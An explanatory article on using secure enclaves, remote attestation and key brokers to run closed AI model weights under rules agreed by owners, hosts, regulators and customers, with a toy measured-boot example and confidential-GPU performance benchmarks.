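# Secure enclaves and the shared governance of closed AI model weights

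## What problem with closed model weights are secure enclaves meant to solve?

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer whose memory the machine's own operator cannot read. Since 2024 the non-profit OpenMined has run trials of enclaves for testing AI models, working with Anthropic, Google, and the British and Singaporean government safety institutes. The larger hope is that a model could run under rules that several organisations have agreed on, without any of them getting hold of the model itself.

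A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine how it responds to any input. Weights are closed when their owner does not publish them.

### Handing over the file, or answering requests

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a file of model weights is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use on a suitable computer. With little skill or money, anyone who receives the file can run the model without the owner's filters, retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, or pass it on, and the owner cannot get the file back. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, people have already posted thousands of variants of advanced published models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with every safety guardrail deliberately removed.

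Releasing only part of a model does not help much. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. Its answers were often offensive, so the researchers released the model without the final piece of code, which produces text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

The usual alternative is an application programming interface, or API. The owner keeps the file on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet and get answers back. This stops the copying and lets the owner watch for abuse and cut off abusers. But the owner can also read every input and change the model or its rules overnight, and users have no independent way to check which model produced an answer.

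Many customers can accept that, but an organisation that tests models with secret questions often can't, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. A model's owner can promise by contract not to log the questions, but the tester must then trust the company to act in good faith and make no mistakes. The tester could ask for the weights instead, but Trask and his co-authors know of no outside tester that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

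So each arrangement determines who decides what counts as misuse. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* describes a choice between trusting the developer and trusting anyone who might download the model. OpenMined thinks neither option is good and proposes enclaves as part of a third.

### Who wants what

The model owner holds the rights to the weights. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) say that owners turn outside researchers away because they worry about their users' private data, the security of their systems and the value of their intellectual property. They consider these worries legitimate but argue that, with privacy-enhancing technologies available, owners can no longer use them as conclusive excuses.

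The host operates the machine on which the model runs. It may be the model's owner, but often it is not, since owners rent computers from cloud providers, and some customers need the model on their own premises because their data may not leave the building or the country. Even a friendly cloud partner can pick up an owner's know-how about running large models at scale, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from the security firm Irregular, the think tank RAND and others. The host, for its part, wants to know that a program it cannot inspect will not harm its network, and it wants to be able to switch the program off.

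Users want their inputs kept private, and they want the model they were promised. Outside evaluators, who test the model, have stronger reasons to want both. A private auditor's livelihood may depend on keeping its test questions secret, and questions about biological weapons may be state secrets. Evaluators also need to know that the owner has not secretly substituted a better-behaved model for the test.

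A regulator has less to keep secret than the other parties. It wants to know how and when people use the model, and it may want a say before anyone loosens a safeguard. With an API, it can get these only through the owner's reports or a legal power to inspect.

### The cryptography, briefly

Encryption scrambles readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which is practically impossible to unscramble without a secret key. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) likens the key to a password that only its holder should know.

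Ordinary systems encrypt data at rest, meaning on a disk, and in transit, meaning on its way across a network. The gap is data in use. A processor working in the normal way needs readable numbers, so the weights lie unencrypted in memory for as long as the model is running, and someone with full control of the machine can copy them. (Purely mathematical methods of computing on encrypted data exist, at a heavy cost in computation.)

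Some kinds of encryption use a pair of keys. The holder publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also sign a file with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

In practice people sign a hash of the file. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long, that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one character in a program changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second program with the same hash. The signer computes *s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*), where *H(m)* is the hash of the file *m*, and sends *s* along with the file. The recipient recomputes *H(m)* and uses the public key to check that *s* matches it. If it does, the holder of that private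 key signed exactly this file, though the file itself may still be faulty or harmful.

The recipient still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement, from someone the recipient already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or device. The makers of enclave chips issue certificates for the chips they sell.

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment in which the processor encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory, using a key that software outside cannot read, so an operator who inspects the memory finds ciphertext. The chip can also sign a hash of the software that the enclave started, with a key that the manufacturer has certified. This is called remote attestation, and it lets a distant owner check which program will receive its weights before sending them to a machine it does not control. Trask and colleagues'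 *Double Blind Evals* does not call the result trustless, but claims that the operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat it, provided that the software inside is trustworthy and the chip's secrets stay secret.

### What counts as shared governance

Shared governance of a model means that no single party can change the agreed rules or run the model outside them. Both conditions are necessary. An owner who needs a regulator's consent to alter a safety filter can still avoid the filter by running an unfiltered copy on another server.

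The definition doesn't cover stopping the model. Somebody always controls the power supply, and in the procedure that *Double Blind Evals* describes, the party that launches the enclave keeps only one special privilege, which is turning it off. A customer who depends on the model will want a contract about shutdown. The owner's original file is a harder problem, because the company that trained the model still has the weights and an enclave in someone else's data centre restricts only the copy there. To share control over the model everywhere, the owner would have to restrict its own copies as well.

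Beers and Toner use "shared governance" in a narrower sense. In the evaluation they describe, each party could approve or deny every computation before it ran. That is enough for a test lasting an afternoon, but a service that runs for years needs rules that stay in force when software is updated, staff change, or people change their minds.

Shared ownership is different from shared governance. Several companies may pool data, computers and talent to build a model and divide the profits, while only one of them holds the password. A sole owner can also give an outsider a binding veto and still keep all the profits.

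Publishing the weights also fails the test, although people often describe it as the democratic option. Shevlane distinguishes between "democratisation" that lets many people use a technology and "democratisation" that gives them a collective say in how others use it. Publication lets everyone use the model but makes common standards impossible, because each holder of a copy sets their own. More careful release schemes, such as the tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), can improve the decision to release weights but cannot retrieve them afterwards. The same work describes open models as catching up with closed ones within a few months. If so, joint control over a given closed model is useful only for a limited period, after which something similar may be free to download.

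Consultation is weaker still. An owner can convene an advisory board, listen politely and do as it likes.

OpenMined describes a range of arrangements. In one, a company shares control of its model with a national regulator and an ethics committee, and any two of the three can approve a use, even if the company opposes it. In another, thousands of people vote, and a use needs some percentage of them to approve it. In the loosest version, any two people out of millions can approve a use, and OpenMined remarks that the model would then feel open because refusals would be very rare. At the other end, OpenMined regards a model controlled by two organisations as still fundamentally closed. That seems right if the concern is representation, but two organisations that can block each other do meet the definition above, and for many purposes an independent veto is what is needed. The any-two-of-millions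 scheme also meets the definition, although it would let anyone with one like-minded friend use the model as they pleased, so meeting the definition guarantees little by itself.

### Where the idea came from

Shared governance derives from a component of "structured transparency", a general framework for sensitive information that Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. One obstacle is the copy problem, which is that whoever receives information also gains control over its use. Handing the information to a trusted overseer only moves the difficulty, because the overseer then knows everything and someone must watch the overseer. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call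 this the recursive oversight problem.

The framework has five components, the first four of which can be illustrated with a letter. An envelope keeps the postman from reading the letter (input privacy). The writer leaves out whatever the recipient should not be able to work out (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote the letter (input verification), and a wax seal shows that nobody tampered with it on the way (output verification). The fifth component, flow governance, concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement, as with a safe-deposit box that needs several keys.

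Trask and colleagues mention enclaves only briefly, as one of ten techniques for input privacy. For joint control, they turn to secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing one another their data. They also warn that enforcing rules precisely does not make the rules good, and say that one should ask whose ideal a system serves.

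Shevlane applied this thinking to AI models and shifted the focus from what people may know to what they may do. Structured access needs "use controls", which limit who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the use controls or building a version without them. He thought both would work much better in the cloud, and called controlling software on a user's own machine an uphill struggle. His chapter mentions trusted hardware only in one row of a table, as a place to keep the key to encrypted weights. He acknowledged the political objection that structured access centralises power in the developer, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access, or that a central repository could host many developers' models and decide who gets what access.

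Shevlane's argument assumed, reasonably in 2022, that whoever operates a machine has the advantage over whoever sets the rules for its use. An enclave changes that premise. If the operator cannot read the machine's memory, a model's owner can place the model in someone else's building and keep much of the control that Shevlane thought only the cloud could provide. Gekker and colleagues list this use, in which closed-weight providers run models on hardware they do not own.

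*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to discussing joint control of models. It suggests that especially sensitive models could be open to research only when several parties approve. It also suggests that a firm might share governance of a model with an outsider to prove that it complies with a norm or a law, because the outsider would then know how and when the model is used. But here too, enclaves appear only in the list of privacy tools, and the example of control is multi-party computation.

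OpenMined's comment on openness joined the two ideas by proposing that stakeholders decide on uses of a model and that an enclave enforce the decision. The comment responded to a February 2024 request for views from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, which received 332 responses according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. The think tank Demos and the software organisation Mozilla then took up the proposal in a report of their own, according to OpenMined's *Open Horizons*. OpenMined is not a neutral party, since it makes PySyft, software for this sort of arrangement. But it acknowledged that the complete system did not exist, and thought it could be ready for production in two to three years, given investment.

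*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an account of a first pilot by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, leaves open whether organisations with different ideas of what must stay secret can agree on a computation at all, a difficulty that hardware cannot remove.

### An invented case

Suppose a company owns a closed model, and customers in another country want to use it but insist that it run in their own country. A data centre there hosts the model. A safety institute is worried about misuse, so the company, the data centre and the institute agree that a filter will screen every request and answer to block, for example, help with making a pathogen. They also agree that nobody may change the filter without the institute's approval.

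Ordinary tools serve them badly. If the owner ships readable weights, the host's engineers can copy the model or delete the filter. If the owner serves the model from its own country through an API, the customers' inputs have to cross the border, and the owner can loosen the filter for a large client without telling the institute. Even without bad intent, an engineer might disable the filter to fix an outage and forget to turn it back on.

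For the agreement to rest on more than promises, each party has to be able to check certain things for itself:

- **The owner** must verify, before it releases the key to the weights, that the distant machine really contains an enclave and that the program inside is the agreed one, with no route for copying the weights out.
- **The institute** must verify that the filter now running is the version it approved, that every request and answer passes through it, and that nobody can start the model with a different filter unless the institute has signed it.
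- **The host** must verify that the sealed program will not attack its network or carry customers' data abroad. It can enforce part of this itself by restricting the enclave's connections.
- **The customers** must verify that the approved model is the one answering them, and that neither the owner nor the host can read what they send.

Hashes and signatures can settle much of this, including whether the filter has changed since the institute approved it. But the institute has to test the filter before signing to find out whether it catches much misuse.

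## How does an enclave hide the weights and prove what it is running?

Cloud companies often rent out shares of a computer, using a program called a hypervisor to divide one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of all of them. An enclave prevents this by encrypting its memory. Evidence of which program is running matters just as much, because a program hidden in this way could still send the weights to anyone.

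### Where the key is, and when the weights are readable

A server's processor keeps most of its data on separate memory chips, which a determined operator can inspect. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor makes a new random key for it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that an encryption circuit sits in the memory controller, the part of the processor that handles traffic to and from memory. With this key, the circuit encrypts the enclave's data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. No software can read the key, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops.

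The weights are therefore encrypted on the memory chips and unencrypted inside the processor. Disks need separate protection. According to Trask and colleagues, software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk with keys that exist only in the protected memory. Those keys are lost when the enclave shuts down, so data that has to survive a restart needs a longer-lived key, which sealing provides.

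The host still allocates memory to the enclave, gives it processor time, and carries its disk and network traffic. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that the host can still see the pattern of memory accesses, though not the memory's contents. It can also see when the enclave is busy, and the size and timing of its messages.

A host that cannot read the memory might still try to corrupt it, for example by putting back an old copy of the ciphertext. For this reason, the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) accepts AMD's basic memory encryption, SEV, but recommends SEV-SNP, which adds integrity protection.

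None of this limits what the program inside can do. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and confirms that it is running exactly the software they chose. The assistant gets its answers from Anthropic's model Claude, so it sends every prompt to servers outside the enclave. Anthropic can read those prompts even though the hardware has worked correctly.

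### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's older enclave technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single application and leaves the operating system outside the protected boundary. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, compare six technologies and find that SGX has the narrowest boundary. A narrow boundary leaves less software to trust. But early SGX had little protected memory, and developers had to write software specially for it.

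AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) instead protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Engineers can move existing software into such a confidential virtual machine with few changes. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) and other software that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. Besides firmware, Trask and colleagues list the operating system's core (the kernel), the program that starts everything else, the software that runs packaged applications, and the application itself. A vulnerability in any of these could expose the weights.

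Trask and colleagues want the enclave's operating system to have no keyboard, mouse, screen or remote login access, because an administrator who can log in to an ordinary system can change the program after outsiders have checked it.

Large models can run in SGX as well as in confidential virtual machines, although SGX was once too small for them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports running Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion weights, under both SGX and TDX on Intel processors. Throughput fell by less than 10% and delays rose by less than 20%.

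The stronger reason for using a confidential virtual machine instead of SGX is that most of the computation in running large models happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform the same few operations on many numbers at once. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's protection for GPUs works only alongside a confidential virtual machine, which contains the driver, the system software that controls the GPU and shares encryption keys with it. SGX leaves that system software outside the enclave.

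In the invented case, the data centre would start one confidential virtual machine containing an operating system, the GPU driver, the misuse filter and the program that runs the model. The owner and the safety institute would then need to know that all four are the agreed versions.

### Measuring each stage of the start

A computer starts in stages. A small program built into the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel, and the kernel eventually starts the applications. In a measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one, called a measurement, before handing over control.

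The hardware doesn't need to keep a separate slot for every file. It combines the measurements in a register, a small store that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) ‖ *m*)

Here *R* is the register's value, *m* is the new measurement, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The register starts from a fixed value and returns to it only on a restart. Such registers are called RTMRs in Intel's TDX and PCRs in the security chips of many ordinary computers.

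A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Let the "hash" be the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00 and the firmware's measurement is 41, so joining them gives 0041, and the remainder is 41. Joining that to the kernel's measurement, 27, gives 4127, and the remainder is 53. Suppose the institute approved a filter with the measurement 63, but an engineer at the data centre has edited one file in it, which changes the measurement to 90.

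| What loads | Its measurement | Register with the approved filter | Register with the edited filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Kernel | 27 | 53 | 53 |
| Filter | 63 or 90 | 28 | 55 |
| Program that runs the model | 18 | **05** | **86** |

The last program is identical in both runs, but the final values differ. An institute that expects 05 and receives 86 knows that something is different. If it also receives the list of separate measurements, it can repeat the arithmetic and find out which file changed.

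With the toy hash, the engineer could still cheat by replacing the last program with one whose measurement is 34. This would turn 55 back into 05, since 5534 leaves a remainder of 5. With a real hash, such a substitute is practically impossible to find. The engineer also cannot write 05 directly into the register.

A file affects the final value only if some stage measures it. If the filter's program is measured but its list of forbidden topics is in an unmeasured settings file, the host could empty the list and the register would still hold 05. The institute therefore has to check which files the system measures as well as the final value.

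### Checking the result from a distance

The number that serves as evidence is still inside someone else's machine. Attestation sends it to a remote party in a form the host cannot forge.

At the factory, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private key from them. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key. In practice, the chip's permanent identity usually certifies a separate attestation key, which signs the reports. Trask and colleagues note that this root of trust fails if the secrets leak or if the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys.

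For the owner in the invented case, a check would go like this:

1. The owner sends the enclave a nonce, which is a random number that it uses only once.
2. The enclave, which made a new pair of keys when it started, asks the processor for a report that contains the nonce and the new public key. The processor adds the measurements and the versions of its firmware, and signs the whole.
3. The owner checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
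4. If everything matches, the owner opens an encrypted channel using the public key in the report. Only then does it send the key to the weights.

In outline, the report is *s* = Sign(attestation key, *H*(measurements ‖ versions ‖ nonce ‖ public key)), sent together with the items it covers.

The nonce stops the host from recording a good report on Monday, changing the filter on Tuesday, and presenting Monday's report again. The public key stops the host from showing the owner a genuine enclave's report while routing the owner's connection to an ordinary machine. Only the enclave that produced the report has the private key needed to set up the channel.

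The safety institute and the customers can make the same check with their own nonces. In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, each participant verifies the report itself, without relying on another participant's verdict or a central service. This is useful for shared governance, where the parties may not trust one another. But each participant needs the right values to compare against. It can compute them by rebuilding the software from public source code, if the build is reproducible, or ask an auditor it trusts to do so.

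Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, because AMD and Intel don't publish the source code of some of their processors' firmware. Trask and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since the same company already vouches for the chip. They add that the host cannot misreport the firmware's version, that a verifier can refuse versions older than some minimum, and that every customer gets the same firmware, so a host cannot use it to target a particular customer. These are good answers to the worry about a dishonest host, but they do less for someone who distrusts the chip's manufacturer or the government it answers to. Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with enclaves in AI governance.

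### Extending the protection to a GPU

While a large model is running, its weights are mostly in the GPU's memory, in plaintext. NVIDIA's GPUs protect them by setting aside a region of that memory and using hardware firewalls to block the main processor and neighbouring GPUs from it. Intel and AMD instead encrypt the data in a server's main memory.

An attacker could in theory probe the memory directly by opening the package it shares with the processor. NVIDIA's threat model excludes this attack, and Gu and colleagues agree that it would be technically difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

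NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture, which gives the GPU its own identity. When the GPU starts, a small security processor inside it checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before letting the firmware run. The GPU and the driver in the confidential virtual machine then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for commands and for data. The GPU also produces a report on its state, signed with a key that traces back to the one burned into the chip.

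A verifier now has two reports to check, one from the processor and one from the GPU. NVIDIA runs a service that compares both with a list of known good values, after which the owner can release the key to its model. Anyone who would rather not depend on that service can run a verifier from NVIDIA locally. The check normally happens once, at the start, so it doesn't slow down individual requests.

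Data still has to travel between the main processor and the GPU over a connection called PCIe, which the host could tap. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts it in an area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its protected region. NVIDIA's system handles commands and the small programs that run on the GPU in the same way, and also signs them so that the host can't insert its own.

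Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, that would remove this detour by letting a GPU exchange encrypted data directly with a confidential virtual machine. The CPU and GPU must both support the standards, and any switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic.

All this adds to the trusted computing base, and much of what it adds is hard to examine. NVIDIA has published the source code of some drivers and attestation tools, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the relevant components are closed. They had to reconstruct the design from patents, a white paper, a conference talk and their own experiments on an H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. They could not determine which of two internal processors produces the attestation report, because the processor named in the talk differs from the one named in the patents. They consider this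 uncertainty harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right, but it still leaves a regulator who has to approve the system in an awkward position.

The GPU's protection also depends on the virtual machine that controls it. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine, the GPU will accept the attacker's commands as legitimate.

### Several GPUs, then several machines

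Many models don't fit on one GPU or run too slowly on one, so their owners split them across several. The GPUs in a server exchange intermediate results over fast links that NVIDIA calls NVLink. How well an enclave protects these links depends on the hardware generation.

NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe on Hopper servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. NVIDIA's summary describes a single confidential virtual machine that includes all eight GPUs and the four switches between them, with attestation for both the GPUs and the switches. The mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted to maintain speed, so an owner who uses it has to accept that intermediate results travel between GPUs inside the server in plaintext.

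The next generation, Blackwell, has circuits that encrypt these links at close to full speed, but software support took a while to arrive. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user could not get the links to appear in an eight-GPU enclave and had to wait for a software release, after which a user reported working systems. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* listed the B200 and B300 servers for single-GPU and multi-GPU use. Every GPU on the server must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so under that design the data centre could not rent half of the server to someone else.

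Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200 GPU, or about 1,460 gigabytes on a server with eight. At one byte per weight, a common compressed format, that is enough for more than a trillion weights and some working data. So a single protected server can run very large models, though perhaps not the largest closed ones, and not always as fast as their owners want.

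NVIDIA is extending the protection to a whole rack. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced the system in January and planned for partners to offer it from the second half of the year. NVIDIA claims it runs at near-normal speed.

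The same NVIDIA page describes a "bare-metal" option, in which an AI company controls and verifies dedicated machines itself and keeps the infrastructure provider out. This suits an owner worried about theft, but it isn't enough for shared governance, because a safety institute would also want to verify the machines itself.

Connecting GPUs beyond a single server or rack is harder. In an ordinary cluster, network cards read and write GPU memory directly, without involving the main processors. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this on current Blackwell systems. Data must instead go from the GPU to its machine's main processor, across the network to the other machine's processor, and then to the other GPU. The transfers between GPU and processor at each end go through the slow encrypted bounce buffers.

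Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate of about 10 gigabytes a second through these buffers for each GPU. Adding processor threads did not help, because only one processor core at a time encrypts data for a given GPU.

This is a particular problem for a common setup in large services, in which some machines process users' prompts and others generate the answers. The first group has to pass large amounts of working data to the second very quickly. Asad and Grunseid did not measure such a service in confidential mode, but they expect it to be harder to build. TDISP could restore the direct route once both GPUs and network cards support it, but their system did not yet have that support.

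Verification also becomes more complicated, because machines that start separately produce separate reports, and the owner needs evidence that every machine handling plaintext is running the agreed software. Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component does not protect the others it exchanges data with. For example, a service with forty attested machines still leaks data if one unattested machine receives their working data.

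### What the protection costs in speed

In July 2026 NVIDIA, which sells the chips, claimed that confidential mode delivers "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its own table, for a model with 397 billion weights, shows losses from 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA left an optional memory feature off in the run without confidential mode, which may have narrowed the gap.

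Asad and Grunseid ran paired tests on one server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential mode was on. They work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a stake in the results too, but they published bad results as well as good ones. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a single H100 on Google's cloud and tested two smaller models. Their study comes from Anonym, a part of Mozilla, and is independent of the chipmaker.

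The table shows how much confidential mode reduced throughput in each test, as a share of normal throughput. Throughput here is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the system produces per second.

| Measured by | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 2,048-token answers, 32 at once | 1.5% |
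| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, 256-token answers | under 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
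| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |

Wang and colleagues report their two losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, dividing the difference by the confidential throughput. The table uses the normal throughput instead, to match the other rows. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their own set-up at under 5%, but they take that figure from a 2023 publication.

The overhead ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on how much a workload communicates. Communication slows down, while the arithmetic inside the GPU runs at practically the same speed in both modes.

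One delay comes from sending the GPU its instructions. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting each piece of work to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The difference adds up because a model may need almost 200 submissions for each step of producing text. In a stripped-down test with 181 submissions per step, a step took 2,644 microseconds in normal mode and 6,358 in confidential mode. Recording the whole sequence in advance and submitting it as one piece reduced the times to 2,500 and 2,589.

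Standard software can also lose time when it copies data. SGLang, a popular program for running language models, normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy. This wait caused the losses of 34% to 39%, and Asad and Grunseid removed almost all of them by moving the copying to a separate worker. They note that the fix is not yet standard, so a team that installs the ordinary version may conclude that the hardware is much slower than it is.

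Encrypting the links between GPUs slowed typical exchanges of data by about 10%, and software cannot remove this slowdown. The GPUs exchange much more data at a time when reading a prompt than when writing the answer token by token, which is why the service with short answers lost 14.4%. In the same series of tests, the loss shrank to about 1% when the answers were eight times as long, although single runs varied by about two percentage points.

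The results from Wang and colleagues are harder to explain. They did not record where the time went, so their losses could come from the older GPU, the software, or the way they sent requests. The GPU's age probably doesn't explain all of the loss, because *Confidential LLM Inference* found much smaller losses on the same type. They also turned Secure Boot off, though operators would probably want it on in a real deployment, so they measured speed on a system that was not fully locked down.

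The figures from Wang and colleagues may still be the safer ones for planning data centre capacity. Users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token than in normal mode, and the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity at first and then testing with real traffic.

Loading a model is also much slower. In one test, Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate of 3.5 gigabytes a second from the main processor to the GPU, compared with 51.6 in normal mode. At those rates, filling a B200's memory would take about 52 seconds instead of less than four. The delay hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks, but it would matter for one that often swaps models.

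An enclave slows training more than it slows running a finished model, because the GPUs exchange more data during training. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer in two set-ups and 24% longer in one that used a more compressed number format.

Engineers also lose some diagnostic tools, because NVIDIA disables detailed timing and profiling of the GPU in confidential mode. Precise timings could leak information about the protected data. When a service inside an enclave slows down, its operators have to find the cause mostly from measurements on the main processor.

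## How are the weights unlocked only on approved machines?

Owners can use a key broker, a service that releases a decryption key only to an enclave whose attestation report meets stated conditions. This saves them from checking each report and sending the key by hand, which would be difficult for a large service that may have dozens of machines restarting at any hour. Whoever sets the broker's conditions decides where the model can run and with what software, so control of the broker matters as much for shared governance as the chip does.

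### From encrypted file to running model

*Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* describes the whole procedure. It is a reference architecture, meaning a detailed design for other companies to copy, and is for owners of closed models whose customers want to run the model on their own machines. NVIDIA published it as a series of separately titled web pages and last updated it in June 2026.

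In the invented case, the owner first makes a random key *K* and encrypts the weights *W* with it:

*C* = Enc(*K*, *W*)

The encrypted file *C* may take up hundreds of gigabytes, while *K* is typically 32 bytes long. The owner can send *C* to the data centre weeks ahead, and the host can store it on ordinary disks and back it up freely. Keeping the weights secret then means keeping *K* secret.

The owner also builds the disk image that the confidential virtual machine will start from. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image should contain only the program that runs the model, the attestation software, the GPU libraries and a few supporting parts. In the invented case, it would also contain the misuse filter. The owner signs the image, records its measurements, and puts *K* in a key vault with the conditions for releasing it.

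NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* then goes roughly as follows:

1. The host starts the virtual machine from the owner's image. The image doesn't contain *K*, so the machine has only ciphertext at this point.
2. A verifier, which may be part of the broker or a separate service, sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects the reports from the processor and the GPU and ties them to that nonce.
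3. The verifier compares the reports with the values it expects. It refuses if the evidence is old, the firmware or the software is unexpected, a security feature is off, the GPU is in the wrong state, or the manufacturer has revoked a certificate.
4. The broker confirms who is asking and that the verifier was satisfied, and sends *K* over a secure channel.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, loads them onto the GPU and starts accepting requests.

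The broker can protect the key in step 4 by wrapping it, which means encrypting it with another key. The broker computes *k* = Enc(*P*, *K*), where *P* is the public key that the enclave made when it started and included in its report. The host carries *k* across its own network and can keep a copy, but cannot decrypt it because the matching private key exists only in the enclave's memory. If the enclave restarts, it makes a new pair of keys and can no longer decrypt the old *k*.

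The conditions that the broker applies could be as short as this:

release *K* only if the signatures are valid, the nonce is fresh, the GPU is in confidential mode, the firmware version is at least *v*, and the measurement is in *A*

Here *v* is the oldest firmware the owner accepts and *A* is the list of approved measurements. In the toy example with two-digit hashes, the virtual machine with the approved filter had the final value 05, so *A* = {05}. The engineer who edited the filter would present 86, which is not in *A*, and get no key.

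At shutdown, the enclave's software deletes any readable temporary files. If the host cuts the power instead, the software can't delete them, but files in main memory or on the enclave's encrypted disk storage become unreadable because their keys are lost. GPU memory holds the weights in plaintext, so a reset has to wipe it before anyone else uses the chip. The file *C* stays where it was for the next start.

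### Who controls the broker?

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties. The five that matter most for the weights are these:

| Party | What it controls | What it must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, virtual machine image, conditions for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, what data goes in, how long outputs and logs are kept | Readable weights, keys |
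| Host | Machines, firmware updates, network, starting the enclave | Readable weights, keys, decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the enclave software | Attestation and measurement tools, patches | The real model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Expected values, the verifier's and broker's settings, the key vault | Administration of the host or the virtual machine, by default |

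The owner writes the conditions and the key-release authority applies them. The same company can do both, but in the implementation NVIDIA tested, the authority's software comes from Fortanix, a security company. One Fortanix product checks the attestation and another stores and releases the keys. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says that both products can run as an online service or on the customer's premises, and that other vendors' key managers could replace them.

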